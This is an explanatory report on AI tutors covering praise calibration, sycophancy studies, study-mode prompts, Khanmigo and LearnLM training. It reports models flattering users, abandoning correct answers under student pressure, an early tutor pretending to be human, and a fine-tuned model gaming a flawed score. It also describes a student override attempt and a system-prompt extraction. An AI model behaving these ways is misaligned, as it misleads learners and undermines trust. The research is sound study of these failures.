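A language model finds each sentence that praises the user and rates its strength, and the researchers add up the ratings to get the observed praise. Warranted praise depends on the quality of the user's contribution minus the quality you would expect from that person, so a five-year-old who solves a simple sum warrants more praise than an engineer who solves it. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 replies by hand, and the team used some of those judgements to set the constants in the formula.

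By those human judgements, GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 17.0% of its replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18.6%. GPT-5.4's rate was 2.8% on school maths problems but 49.6% on moral reasoning, where it's harder to say what a good answer is. Most of the excessive praise was for users' work rather than their intelligence, such as calling ordinary arguments insightful or nuanced. These were general chats without tutoring instructions, but the results suggest that an AI tutor for essays needs closer monitoring than one for algebra.

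The models also adjusted their praise too little. From the replies that warranted the least praise to those that warranted the most, GPT-5.4's average praise score rose only from 0.43 to 1.87, while the warranted score rose from 0.04 to 8.12. The exact size of that gap depends on the formula, but the models clearly gave a fair amount of praise to work that deserved almost none. Students often ask tutors questions like "What do you think?", and adding that question to the user's message raised Claude's rate of excessive praise from 10.0% to 13.9% and that of the open model Qwen3 30B from 20.4% to 37.7%.

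Developers who want to penalise excessive praise in training need a way to detect it automatically, which is hard. Given one reply with excessive praise and one without, GPT-5.4 as a judge gave the first the higher score for it about 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The formula did so 92% of the time. When two experienced schoolteachers who had not seen the formula labelled the replies, GPT-5.4 agreed with their labels 70% of the time and the formula 84%.

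A general reward for kindness is unlikely to help. Chang and colleagues trained their maths tutor using eight scores, including one for emotional support. The model scored 90.7 out of 100 for emotional support before any training, which left little room for improvement, and 93.3 afterwards. Its score for encouraging metacognition, by comparison, rose from 37.0 to 82.6. The emotional support score also doesn't appear to have measured whether students had earned the support.

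### Encouragement and sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. When the algebra student mistakenly writes 4x − 3 = 20, an encouraging tutor says the mistake is fixable, while a sycophantic one accepts the equation as correct.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tested whether tutors give in when a student pushes back. In each conversation, a scripted student states one of 360 misconceptions from six subjects, the tutor replies, and the student then presses the tutor to agree. The student may claim that their notes support them, plead "please don't tell me I'm wrong", or defend the mistake with advanced ideas that don't apply at that level. The table shows how often the tutor's next reply endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction.

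| Pressure | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Plea not to hear that they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Misapplied advanced ideas | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Overall, 14.1% of the 4,529 replies failed. The two models failed about equally often but under different kinds of pressure, so a single score would not show what each one needs to improve. How confidently the student stated the misconception made little consistent difference.

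These figures depend heavily on who judged the replies. GPT-5.2, one of the two LLM judges, didn't label any of its own replies as sycophantic, while Kasneci and Kasneci eventually counted 322 that were. In about four-fifths of all the counted cases, the two judges had disagreed and the researchers decided. They may have been strict, since they were looking for this failure. However, when they checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, they found sycophancy in 10, and if that rate held throughout, the true figure would be above 20%. The test also didn't include a version where the student replied without pressure, so it can't show how much of the sycophancy the pressure caused. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

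Kasneci and Kasneci consider the objection that a softer reply may be good teaching, since blunt correction can discourage a student and some feedback lowers performance. They accept that a tutor may hedge, sympathise and follow a teacher's conventions, and count a reply as a failure only if it leaves the misconception standing. A reply to the algebra student's plea can be gentle and still correct the mistake:

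> I can tell this is getting tiring. Your plan is fine, but the line isn't right yet. Do 4(x − 3) and 4x − 3 give the same value when x = 10?

### What ratings of warmth reward

Training can make models more flattering when it rewards them for being liked. The educators who played students for *LearnLM* rated how warm and competent each tutor seemed, and whether they would use it again. Warmth strongly predicted willingness to use the tutor again, even among tutors that seemed equally competent. A developer who rewards return visits or satisfaction will therefore also reward whatever makes a tutor seem warm. That could be patience or timely encouragement, but it could also be praise for incorrect work, which is easier to produce. But the correlation doesn't show that flattery made the educators like a tutor more.

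Better evidence comes from ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The LearnLM team took a safer approach by asking raters how well each reply followed the teaching instructions. This protects against flattery only if the instructions themselves discourage it. One of the team's example instructions, "Use a motivating tone", could still lead raters to prefer the reply with more praise. Training can also result in too little encouragement, since a tutor rewarded only for a simulated student's learning gain seldom affirms anything the student does.

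Even raters who want the same quality in a tutor may disagree about which responses have it. Conversation style came up in 30 of 94 comments favouring LearnLM and 29 of 80 favouring another model. One educator found LearnLM "a bit patronizing", while another called it "warmer and more encouraging". A reward model trained to predict an average rating would miss this disagreement. A nervous 12-year-old and an adult revising algebra for work probably shouldn't get the same tone.

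### Effort and stress with a real tutor

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge (2026) compared how students felt while working with a human teacher, an AI tutor or a web search engine. They randomly assigned 149 students aged 16 to 18 from a sixth-form college in England to one of the three. The AI tutor was Khanmigo Lite, a simplified version of Khan Academy's AI tutor, and the search engine had its AI features switched off. The teacher and the AI tutor both guided students without giving them the answers. The eight maths questions were deliberately above the students' level, and students could decide how many to attempt (Ennion, 2025, *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*).

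The students worked for two rounds of 20 minutes, rating their effort and the difficulty from 1 to 5 after each. According to News Anyway, students with the AI tutor reported significantly more effort after the second round than those with the human tutor. But the human tutor's students attempted the most questions overall, and their difficulty ratings fell by 0.39 points between rounds, compared with 0.16 for the AI group and 0.15 for the search group. Afterwards, 5.8% of the students with a human tutor said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with Khanmigo Lite and 32% of those using web search. The type of help did not affect whether students chose harder problems next.

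Ennion and McLellan describe the chatbot as a "relentless digital coach" that kept students working without making the work feel much easier. Higher effort could therefore mean that students were persevering, or that they were working harder because the tutor had not found what was confusing them. Ennion thinks a teacher is better at noticing confusion and frustration, which fits the edits that Eedi's tutors made.

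The stress figures come from few students. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, in *研究：AI辅导解数学难题与减压 效果不及真人教师*, reports 154 valid questionnaires, and the percentages match 3 of 52 students, 10 of 52 and 16 of 50. If those are the actual counts, the gap between the human and AI tutors is seven students. The study covered one session at one college, with problems chosen to be too hard, so it can't show how students would feel after a term of ordinary homework. It also didn't vary the chatbot's tone, so students may have been less stressed than with web search because of its hints and not its encouragement.

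An encouraging tone doesn't make up for help that students can't use. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher in Indiana, liked Khanmigo's encouraging manner, according to Mediabistro's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. But her students found the tutor frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer.

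## Specifying a tutor in words: study modes and Khanmigo

A developer can write a page of plain English instructing a general chatbot to give hints, ask questions and offer honest praise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Khan Academy all built tutors this way. Prompts are easy to write and quick to revise, but they don't change the underlying model, which still tends to give students the answer.

### Hard rules and soft rules

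A model takes its system instruction into account every time it writes a reply. Here is an invented one for a tutor that helps with equations such as 4(x − 3) = 20:

> You help 12-year-olds with linear equations. Never state the value of x. Ask one question per message. If two hints on the same step fail, solve a different equation with the same structure, then return to the student's. Use a motivating tone.

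When the student sends 4x − 3 = 20 and asks for help, the model now has a target age, a rule about what not to do, and a plan for when hints fail, none of which are in the student's message.

"Never state the value of x" is a hard rule because it allows no exceptions and any reader can tell whether a reply breaks it. "Use a motivating tone" is a soft rule because motivation comes in degrees and two teachers might judge it differently. Developers can test a hard rule automatically, but a tutor can obey it and still do the student's work, for example by writing "You now have 4x = 32, so divide both sides by 4." A soft rule covers situations the developer didn't think of, but the model has to interpret it, and may take "motivating" to mean praise for every line.

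A student may also tell the tutor to ignore its rules. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (May 2024), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example of this. A developer has set up a maths tutor for children aged 9 to 11, and a child tells it to forget its instructions and solve the problem. Under the spec, the model should keep guiding the child.

Even a hard rule only makes some replies much less likely, and the model can still write x = 8. A developer who needs a guarantee has to add ordinary software, such as the code that switched the Carnegie Mellon tutor to new instructions after six failed replies.

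### ChatGPT's study mode

OpenAI launched study mode in July 2025 as an option that students turn on. It used the ordinary ChatGPT models with extra system instructions. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), OpenAI wrote these instructions with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts to encourage five behaviours: encouraging active participation, managing cognitive load, developing metacognition, fostering curiosity, and giving supportive feedback that students can act on. Four of these closely match Google's principles, and OpenAI promises Google's fifth, adapting to the learner, elsewhere in its announcement. The two companies seem to disagree very little about what a tutor should do, at least in statements this general.

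The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published part of study mode's instructions on his blog, in a post titled *OpenAI*. He got them by asking study mode to print its prompt, and thinks they are real because several ways of asking produced the same text.

The extract opens with a list headed "STRICT RULES". Under these rules, the model should find out the user's goals and school year, and aim at a 10th-grade student (about 15 or 16 years old) if the user doesn't answer. It should build on what the user knows, guide with questions and small steps, check after hard parts that the user can restate the idea, and vary the activities. A ban on doing the user's work follows in capital letters. According to a separate section on tone, the model should be warm and patient, use few emoji, and keep its replies short.

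Most of these rules are soft, despite the heading. For example, no single reply can break "Vary the rhythm". The ban looks hard, and the next sentence applies it to homework questions, but the model has to guess what counts as homework. The equation 4(x − 3) = 20 might come from a student doing tonight's worksheet or from a parent checking it. Willison's extract also sets no limit on how many hints can fail before the tutor should explain.

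*First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode* describes an early test by Leon Furze, who teaches and advises schools on AI. He gave study mode a problem from an advanced school maths course. With o3, a reasoning model that paying subscribers could choose, the reply was short and prompted him to recall related topics. With GPT-4o, the default model and the one free users got, study mode solved the problem for him step by step. GPT-4o's answer was much the same with study mode switched off.

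This was only one problem, but both models presumably had the same instructions, so the difference probably came from how well each model followed them. Students who paid nothing got the worse tutor. ChatGPT also did poorly on the soft rules. When Furze asked for help with the term "synecdoche", it asked several questions and then started a quiz without waiting for a reply. When he asked what the point was, it praised him for asking.

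OpenAI had accepted some inconsistency in advance, because using instructions let it change the tutor quickly in response to students. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked best. Both models Furze used are now old, but OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, still warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

By then study mode worked on every plan and with every ChatGPT model. A student leaves it by deleting the Study icon from the message box. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts* (2026) reported in May that study mode seemed to have disappeared from the menu, although typing a command still opened it.

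OpenAI has since given adults more control. In August 2026 it introduced a separate version of ChatGPT for users it believes are under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). If a teenager seems to be looking for a shortcut through an assignment, ChatGPT can suggest study mode. Parents can also schedule study hours, during which new chats start in study mode. The schedule doesn't cover existing chats, projects or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT), so students can easily avoid study mode by using one of those. In some workspaces on ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions, an administrator can require study mode for all ordinary chats.

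### Claude's learning mode and Gemini's Guided Learning

Anthropic had released a learning mode for universities a few months earlier, in April 2025. It worked inside Projects, the folders where Claude users keep conversations about one assignment or topic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) lists four behaviours. Claude should guide instead of answering, ask Socratic questions such as what evidence supports a conclusion, emphasise the core concepts behind a problem, and provide templates for things like research papers and study guides. The templates fit oddly with the other three, because an outline saves the student from deciding how to organise an essay, which may be part of what the student is supposed to learn.

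In August 2025 Anthropic opened the mode to all users through a menu of writing styles. Like study mode, it ran on changed system prompts, with no extra training of the model, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features* reported. To keep the learner active in a version for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Claude wrote most of a program but occasionally stopped and left a marked gap where the user had to write five to ten lines, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. Such a gap is easier to specify than a good question, and the learner can see exactly what is left to do.

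The general version has since become harder to find. In 2026 Anthropic began replacing styles with "skills", sets of instructions that users add to Claude. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* explains that Learning is still available as a skill, but a student now has to find it in a directory, install it and activate it in a conversation. The route is easier at universities that buy Claude for Education, where users see a ready-made Study Project with instructions by Anthropic and can write instructions for their own projects, according to the University of Pittsburgh. Schoolchildren aren't supposed to use Claude, because its minimum age is 18. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers*, a product for American schools launched in 2026, is for educators only.

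Without the skill, a student gets Claude's ordinary behaviour. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in writing it, but Claude should treat the request differently if the person has said they want to improve. A student who types only "solve 4(x − 3) = 20" hasn't said that. The under-18 part of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers dependence, but the emotional kind, which ChatGPT shouldn't encourage.

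Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in early August 2025, between the other two companies' launches for general users. It is also a mode that students choose. By then, the LearnLM team had spent more than a year training Gemini models to teach, so Guided Learning probably depends less on its prompt than study mode did at launch.

### Khanmigo

Khan Academy released Khanmigo in 2023, about two years before any of these modes. Its early activities all ran on written prompts to GPT-4, according to Khan Academy's *Prompt Engineering a Lesson Plan*. Kristen DiCerbo, the organisation's chief learning officer, describes a prompt that makes the model lead students through what they already know and perhaps offer a step, but not the answer.

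A document called *Tutor Me* appears to contain the prompt for Khanmigo Lite, the simplified version that Ennion and McLellan's students used. It is an unofficial copy, so details may be wrong or out of date. The prompt's hard rules are much stricter than OpenAI's. The model must never give the answer, must find out where the student is stuck before helping, and must check the maths by running code. It may teach a method, but only on a different problem. If a student asks for help three times without making a real effort, the model must stop giving hints and ask which part of the last hint the student didn't understand. Under the soft rules, the model should be kind and supportive and remind students that mistakes help people learn.

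The prompt also includes a short example of a conversation the tutor should avoid. A student asks about 2x = 4 and says "I don't know" twice, and the tutor then announces that x = 2 and congratulates the student. An example like this is a good way to specify behaviour that is easier to recognise than to define.

However, the same rule treats "no" and other low-effort replies as signs that the student isn't trying. A student who has never expanded a bracket will also say "I don't know". Under the contingent rule that student should get more help, but here the tutor becomes firmer. The prompt does allow the model to solve a similar problem, which could help this student if the model does it. The prompt also tells the model to keep the prompt secret, and if the copy is genuine, that hard rule failed.

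*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes the full Khanmigo, which now has a separate prompt for each feature and software that screens students' messages. In practice exercises, the tutor's prompt includes the problem and its correct answer, and a separate "math agent" checks the student's work by running code. The tutor must not give the final answer before the student submits an attempt, but can discuss the whole solution afterwards. Students can also open fixed hints or a worked example without involving the tutor.

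Lifting the ban once a student submits an answer is better than making it permanent, because the software can detect a submission and the model doesn't have to judge whether the student has tried hard enough. A student could submit a wild guess to get to the discussion, but would usually get the question wrong.

Khan Academy has also changed when the tutor appears. In a Tennessee trial of the 2023 version, students largely stopped using it once it refused to give answers (Barshay, 2026, *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*). That version was in a separate tab, while the new one is part of the exercises. Students who ask for help before trying a problem get little more than a hint and some encouragement. After a wrong answer, the tutor appears automatically and offers to work through the problem with them. It also asks students to explain how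 they got an answer, although Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, notes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that they can still choose not to reply. The tutor can now also draw interactive diagrams and respond when a student moves part of a graph (Khan Academy, *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice*).

The table compares the four designs.

| | ChatGPT study mode | Claude Learning | Gemini Guided Learning | Khanmigo |
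|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off? | The student, unless an Edu administrator requires it | The student, who has to install it first | The student | The school; students can ignore it |
| Prompt or training? | Prompt at launch, with plans to train it in | Prompt | Probably both | Prompts, plus software that checks the maths |
| What if the student insists on an answer? | It should keep guiding, but sometimes answers | It should keep guiding, but the student can turn it off | The student can leave the mode | Only hints before an attempt; full discussion after one |
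| What can a teacher or school set? | Some Edu administrators can make it compulsory | University users can write instructions for their own projects | Unclear | Schools can turn the tutor off |

### The argument over prompting

In May 2024, Jurenka and colleagues argued that prompting wasn't enough to make a good tutor. The prompt writer has to put good teaching into words, including when each rule applies and its exceptions, and they thought teaching too nuanced for that. A prompted tutor would share a weakness with older tutoring programs, which could only do what somebody had written down. They also found prompted models unreliable. Earlier training had pushed the models towards being as helpful as possible in a single reply, and an instruction could only partly undo that training.

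By December the LearnLM team thought that prompting would probably remain the best way for developers to specify how a tutor behaves. The team was still training its model, but now to follow teaching instructions more closely, which deals with the unreliability of prompting. The developer or teacher still has to find the right words, but they at least know the class.

Khan Academy's experiments with real students suggest that newer models follow instructions better. When Udeshi and colleagues moved the exercise tutor from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 without rewriting the prompt for the new model, the tutor gave away the final answer about 97% less often. Some of the improvement may not last, since students soon find new ways to coax answers out of the tutor.

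The same experiments show that the effects of changing the instructions are hard to predict. In one, the team added an estimate of how well the student knew the skill and a request to "tailor your tutoring style". Neither addition was about withholding answers, but the tutor gave answers away 55% less often. In another, the team cut back the advice that the math agent passed to the tutor, mainly to make replies faster. The tutor gave away 85.5% fewer answers, but students' cognitive engagement, as rated by an LLM judge, fell by 18%. Udeshi and colleagues think engagement fell because students who couldn't get the answer kept asking for it.

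Giving away fewer answers didn't clearly help students learn, either. The team's main measure for exercises is whether a student who has just used the tutor gets the next problem right without it. Moving the tutor to GPT-4.1 had no statistically significant effect on that measure. Two changes that gave the tutor more information seemed to do better. Adding a summary of the student's recent attempts raised success on the next problem by 3.4%, although the margin of error was 3.8%. Giving the tutor the student's level on earlier skills, and telling it to suggest a review and show a worked example, raised success by 2.7%, with a margin of error of 2.5%.

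A prompt can evidently specify some of what makes teaching good. The Gemini and Claude models that Macina and colleagues tested for rigour did much better when the prompt included the scoring criteria. But the judge used the same criteria, so part of the gain may come from tailoring responses to them.

But a bad instruction does more harm when a model follows it more closely. The short chemistry prompt led GPT-5.6 to answer every stuck student with another question, whereas GPT-4o in study mode at least explained something, if only by mistake. The 2024 complaint about unreliable models is therefore weaker now, and the difficulty of writing down the exceptions matters more. The invented instruction for the algebra tutor handles one exception in a single sentence, by having the tutor solve a similar equation after two failed hints. Somebody still has to choose that number, because the research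 on hints doesn't establish how many failed hints to allow.

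## Fine-tuning on example dialogues and expert preferences

A developer who can't put a teaching rule into words can train a model on examples of it instead. Google's LearnLM team began with example conversations for a model to imitate, and later added experts' judgements of the model's replies. Suitable examples were hard to find. Jurenka and colleagues knew of only four public datasets of human tutoring, all with weaknesses such as poor teaching, small size or noisy transcripts.

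### The data behind LearnLM-Tutor

The team made five datasets for LearnLM-Tutor, the model it described in May 2024. To get human tutoring chats, it paid learners and tutors to message each other for 45 minutes about an educational video the learner had picked. Both sides found strict turn-taking very hard, so the team let them send messages at any time. As a result, some of the 100 transcripts have questions and answers out of order. The tutors also talked about their own lives and made remarks like "looks like our time is up", and the quality of their teaching varied.

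In the role-play data, one language model played the tutor and another the learner. The learner model picked a state, such as making a mistake, and the software secretly passed that state to the tutor model. If the learner model wrote 4x − 3 = 20 as a deliberate error, the tutor model's input would already flag the mistake, whereas a real tutor would have to notice it. The resulting conversations stayed consistent over many turns but could be stilted, so the researchers filtered and edited them.

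The maths dialogues were based on GSM8K, a public collection of word problems with step-by-step solutions. Each tutor turn was the next step of the solution, reworded as guidance. One model wrote the learner's replies, some of them wrong, and another smoothed the wording. People had written the solutions, so the maths was more likely to be right than if a model had invented everything.

Teachers helped write a small number of "golden" conversations. Each had a lesson, a short description of the learner and a list of behaviours to include, such as changing an explanation after the learner's feedback. Writing them took a lot of work, even with a model suggesting some of the lines.

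Finally, the safety data paired harmful or inappropriate questions with good replies, often a short refusal followed by a return to the lesson. Earlier versions of the tutor had handled some of these questions badly.

Jurenka and colleagues found that the model learned style, such as when to pause and encourage, from the more human-written examples, and substance, such as how to find and correct a mistake, from the more synthetic ones.

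### From M0 to M4

The team trained five versions of the tutor, numbered M0 to M4, on different mixtures of this data. In the table, "teaching" is the average score that experts gave individual replies, and "withholding" is how well learners thought the tutor avoided giving away answers. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The last column shows how often the tutor pretended to be human when a test question invited it to, such as one about its long weekend.

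| Version | Training data | Teaching | Withholding | Pretended to be human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Human chats | 0.57 | 0.61 | 62% |
| M1 | Human chats, role-play | 0.59 | 0.44 | 2% |
| M2 | Role-play, maths dialogues, a tenth of the golden conversations | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0% |
| M3 | Role-play, maths dialogues, all golden conversations, most of the safety data | 0.92 | 0.78 | 2% |
| M4 (LearnLM-Tutor) | As M3, with double weight on golden conversations and all the safety data | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0% |

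The teaching score rose most between M1 and M2, when the team dropped the human chats and added the maths dialogues and the first golden conversations. Because these changes happened together, it's impossible to tell from the scores which one mattered most. M4 also started from a better model, Gemini 1.0, while the other four started from Google's older PaLM 2.

According to Jurenka and colleagues, the human chats were of limited value partly because an AI tutor should behave differently from a human one. A human tutor can remember last week's lesson, notice a frown and talk truthfully about their weekend. M0, which learned only from people, often claimed to have a human life too. Text chats between strangers also leave out much of what makes human tutors good, such as knowing the student and working on the same piece of paper.

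Better human data may still help. In *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) fine-tuned a model on 100,000 hours of one-to-one tutoring at Polygence, a company whose mentors guide students through projects that typically last four to six months. These students had real work to finish, unlike Google's paid learners, who had a single session. In simulated conversations, fine-tuning doubled the time students spent talking and increased the number of turns by 50%.

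These results are encouraging but preliminary. The simulated students were models trained on data from the same company, where two of the three authors work. The tests also didn't measure whether students who talk more learn more.

Fine-tuning also gave LearnLM-Tutor some unwanted behaviours. Many training conversations praised students for asking questions, and early versions of the model praised harmful questions before declining to answer them. M0 did this in 73% of tests, but after the team filtered the data and added safety examples, M4 did it in 2%. M4 also seemed worse than ordinary Gemini at recognising when a student was right, perhaps because the team had tried to train it not to flatter students.

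Experts who compared pairs of conversations preferred LearnLM-Tutor to Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt on four of five questions and had no preference on accuracy. The difference was statistically significant on only two of the 27 statements about the tutor's behaviour, both about getting the student to take part.

M3 was far better than PaLM 2, but M4's lead over Gemini 1.0 was much smaller. The training data had changed little between M3 and M4, so the lead probably shrank because Gemini 1.0 was better than PaLM 2. A team that fine-tunes a finished model has to repeat the work for each new one, and may gain less each time.

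### Training a model to follow a teacher's instructions

LearnLM-Tutor had learned roughly one way of teaching. By December 2024 the team wanted teachers and developers to choose the style, so it changed its training data to open every conversation with a system instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. *LearnLM* calls this "pedagogical instruction following".

Suppose a student writes 4x − 3 = 20 in two training conversations. The first opens with the instruction "Ask one question at a time and never state the answer", and the tutor asks what the 4 multiplies. The second opens with "After an error, show a full solution to a similar problem", and the tutor solves 3(x − 5) = 12. Because the student's message is the same in both, the model can predict the right reply only by using the instruction. With enough examples like these, it should learn to follow instructions it hasn't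 seen before.

This doesn't work if the instructions are vague. If both conversations open with "Be a good tutor", the instruction fits the two replies equally well and gives no help in predicting either:

> P(reply | vague instruction, conversation) = P(reply | conversation)

Here P is the probability of the reply, given what comes after the bar. The model predicts the reply just as well without a vague instruction, so it learns to ignore the instruction. The LearnLM team therefore considers vague instructions counterproductive. The model may then also ignore a real teacher's instruction, even a precise one.

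### Mixing the data into Gemini's training

The team fine-tuned LearnLM-Tutor after Google had finished training the ordinary Gemini model. For LearnLM, the team instead used co-training, mixing the teaching data into the later stages of Gemini's own training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Without the instructions, examples in the mixture would contradict each other. An ordinary example might respond to 4(x − 3) = 20 with x = 8, while a teaching example might respond with a question. The instruction specifies which kind of reply to give, so the model can learn to teach when asked to and answer normally otherwise.

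Co-training also protects the model's other abilities. A model that trains only on tutoring conversations may get worse at reasoning, factual accuracy or safety, a problem known as forgetting. LearnLM-Tutor kept its scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths but praised harmful questions, which shows that standard tests can miss this kind of damage. Co-training also lets the team add the teaching data to each new Gemini's training instead of starting again.

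### Preferences and imitation

LearnLM-Tutor had learned only by imitation. Jurenka and colleagues thought reinforcement learning was more promising but worried about collecting the ratings it requires. Experts disagree about what good teaching is, several replies to a student may be equally good, and it wasn't clear whether learners or teachers should judge them.

The new approach made the raters' job easier because they judged how closely each reply followed the conversation's instruction rather than whether it was good teaching in general. The team trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to score LearnLM's replies during reinforcement learning.

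Imitation made the model somewhat better at following teaching instructions, and reinforcement learning was significantly more effective, although the team gives no figures. The team explains that the ratings often capture subtle differences in how a model interprets an instruction during a long conversation. For example, if an instruction asks for a hint before any explanation, "Look at the 4 again" follows it, but "Look at the 4 again, because it multiplies the 3 as well" does not, because it includes the explanation. An example conversation shows the model only the good reply, while a rater who compares the two can mark the other one down.

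The raters still labelled individual replies, however, so their ratings didn't reflect what a question led to later.

Fine-tuning can also make a tutor worse if developers train it towards a flawed score. In an experiment in *The learner who does not learn*, models read a short description of a learner and planned five activities, making five choices for each, such as how much support to give. The researchers used a metric that scored every choice separately against that same description. They then fine-tuned an open model to make higher-scoring choices in the cases where a leading AI tutor had done worst.

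The average score for those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when 31 trained educators rated the plans without knowing which model had produced them, they gave the fine-tuned model's plans 3.03 on average, compared with 4.46 for the originals. The fine-tuned model had learned to repeat the highest-scoring choices in all five activities, so a beginner would get as much support in the last activity as in the first, even though they should have learned something in between.

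The models in this experiment wrote lesson plans and didn't talk to students, but a developer could make the same mistake with dialogues by scoring each reply separately. The golden conversations were less prone to this mistake, because a whole conversation can show the tutor giving less help as the student improves.

### The December 2024 evaluation

The team tested LearnLM on 49 scenarios against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the base model for LearnLM. Each scenario included a learner's goal and personality, an opening message, a plan for the conversation and a system instruction for the tutor. In one, a bored high-school student asks for a quick explanation of Yorick's skull in *Hamlet* and keeps trying to change the subject.

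An educator played each scenario twice, once with LearnLM and once with another model, without knowing which was which. An average of three other experts then compared each pair of conversations. This produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments.

The experts preferred LearnLM to all three models, with an average preference strength of +31% over GPT-4o, +11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and +13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures are averages of ratings on a seven-point scale, from one tutor being "much better" to the other being "much better", not the share of experts who preferred LearnLM. If 100% means that every expert chose "much better" for LearnLM, +31% is roughly equivalent to every expert choosing "slightly better".

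The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most useful for judging the training, because the two models differed mainly in their teaching data. All the models received the same instructions, but LearnLM had been trained to follow instructions of this kind. The result is therefore good evidence that the training worked as intended, but weaker evidence that LearnLM was a better tutor in general.

*LearnLM* gives the number of educators who played learners as 186 in one place and 168 in another, and the number of experts who judged the conversations as 248 and 228. The paper doesn't explain the differences, which are too small to change the overall picture.

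A bigger problem is that the educators who played learners only partly agreed with the judges. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges may have noticed good teaching that is hard to appreciate while playing a bored student. They may also have rewarded behaviour that looks good in a transcript but doesn't help the person in the conversation.

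The educators' comments suggest that withholding answers was part of the disagreement. Educators mentioned whether the tutor gave away answers in 32 of 94 comments favouring LearnLM and 15 of 80 favouring another model. These counts include both praise for guiding students through the steps and the complaint that LearnLM withheld too much, so we can't tell how common the complaint was.

### What became of LearnLM

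Some of the teaching data was already in Gemini 2.0 when the team published these results. In May 2025, *Learn in newer, deeper ways with Gemini* (Gomes, 2025) announced that Google was building LearnLM directly into Gemini 2.5. That month, Google also published *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, a new comparison with a similar design and newer models.

This time, 189 educators played learners in 1,333 pairs of conversations, and 206 experts compared them. Excluding ties, the experts judged Gemini 2.5 Pro the better tutor in 82% of its match-ups with GPT-4o, 74% with OpenAI's o3, 71% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% with ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app. These figures are shares of match-ups, so they aren't comparable with the preference strengths from 2024.

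Gemini 2.5 Pro also did best at rewriting articles for a particular school grade. It missed the target reading level by about one grade on average, while ChatGPT-4o, in second place, missed by 1.74 grades. Both models correctly marked 84.1% of short answers from students in Ghana.

The arena can't show how much LearnLM contributed to these results, because it didn't include a version of Gemini 2.5 without the teaching data. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a stronger model than its predecessors in many other ways. Of the two versions of GPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o came second for teaching quality and the older one came last, so updates to a general chatbot can evidently change how well it teaches.

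All the models in both evaluations are now old, and LearnLM is no longer a separate model. Its capabilities have been part of Gemini since the 2.5 series, according to Google's developer page, also titled *LearnLM* and last updated in April 2026. Google still uses the name for its work on teaching, including later classroom trials of Gemini.

LearnLM's data may matter less now that general models, including ones Google didn't train, respond so well to a detailed tutoring prompt.

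## Reinforcement learning with simulated students

With a simulated student, reinforcement learning can reward a tutor for a whole conversation instead of a single reply, and the tutor can practise thousands of times without taking real students' time. Choosing what to reward is difficult. Researchers have tried basing the reward on the student's success on the problem the tutor helped with, a judge's opinion of the teaching, and the student's success on a new problem.

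### The training loop

The tutor model talks to the simulated student about a problem until it ends the conversation or runs out of turns. The student then takes a test, or a judge reads the transcript, and the software turns the result into a reward. An algorithm uses the reward to adjust the tutor, and the loop starts again.

A high score here means high compared with other attempts at the same problem. In TutorRL, the system that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues built in 2025, the tutor has eight separate conversations about each problem. The algorithm calculates an "advantage" for each one:

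> advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose eight conversations about 4(x − 3) = 20 earn an average reward of 0.5. If one earns 0.8, training makes the tutor's words in that conversation more likely. If another earns 0.2, training makes the tutor's words in that one less likely. The same advantage applies to everything the tutor wrote in a conversation, so a pointless remark gets as much credit as the question that helped. If two ways of tutoring always earn the same reward, training doesn't push the tutor towards either.

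The student model doesn't change during this process. When researchers report that it "learned", they mean that having the conversation in its context helps it answer, much as a page of notes would.

### TutorRL: a test on the same problem

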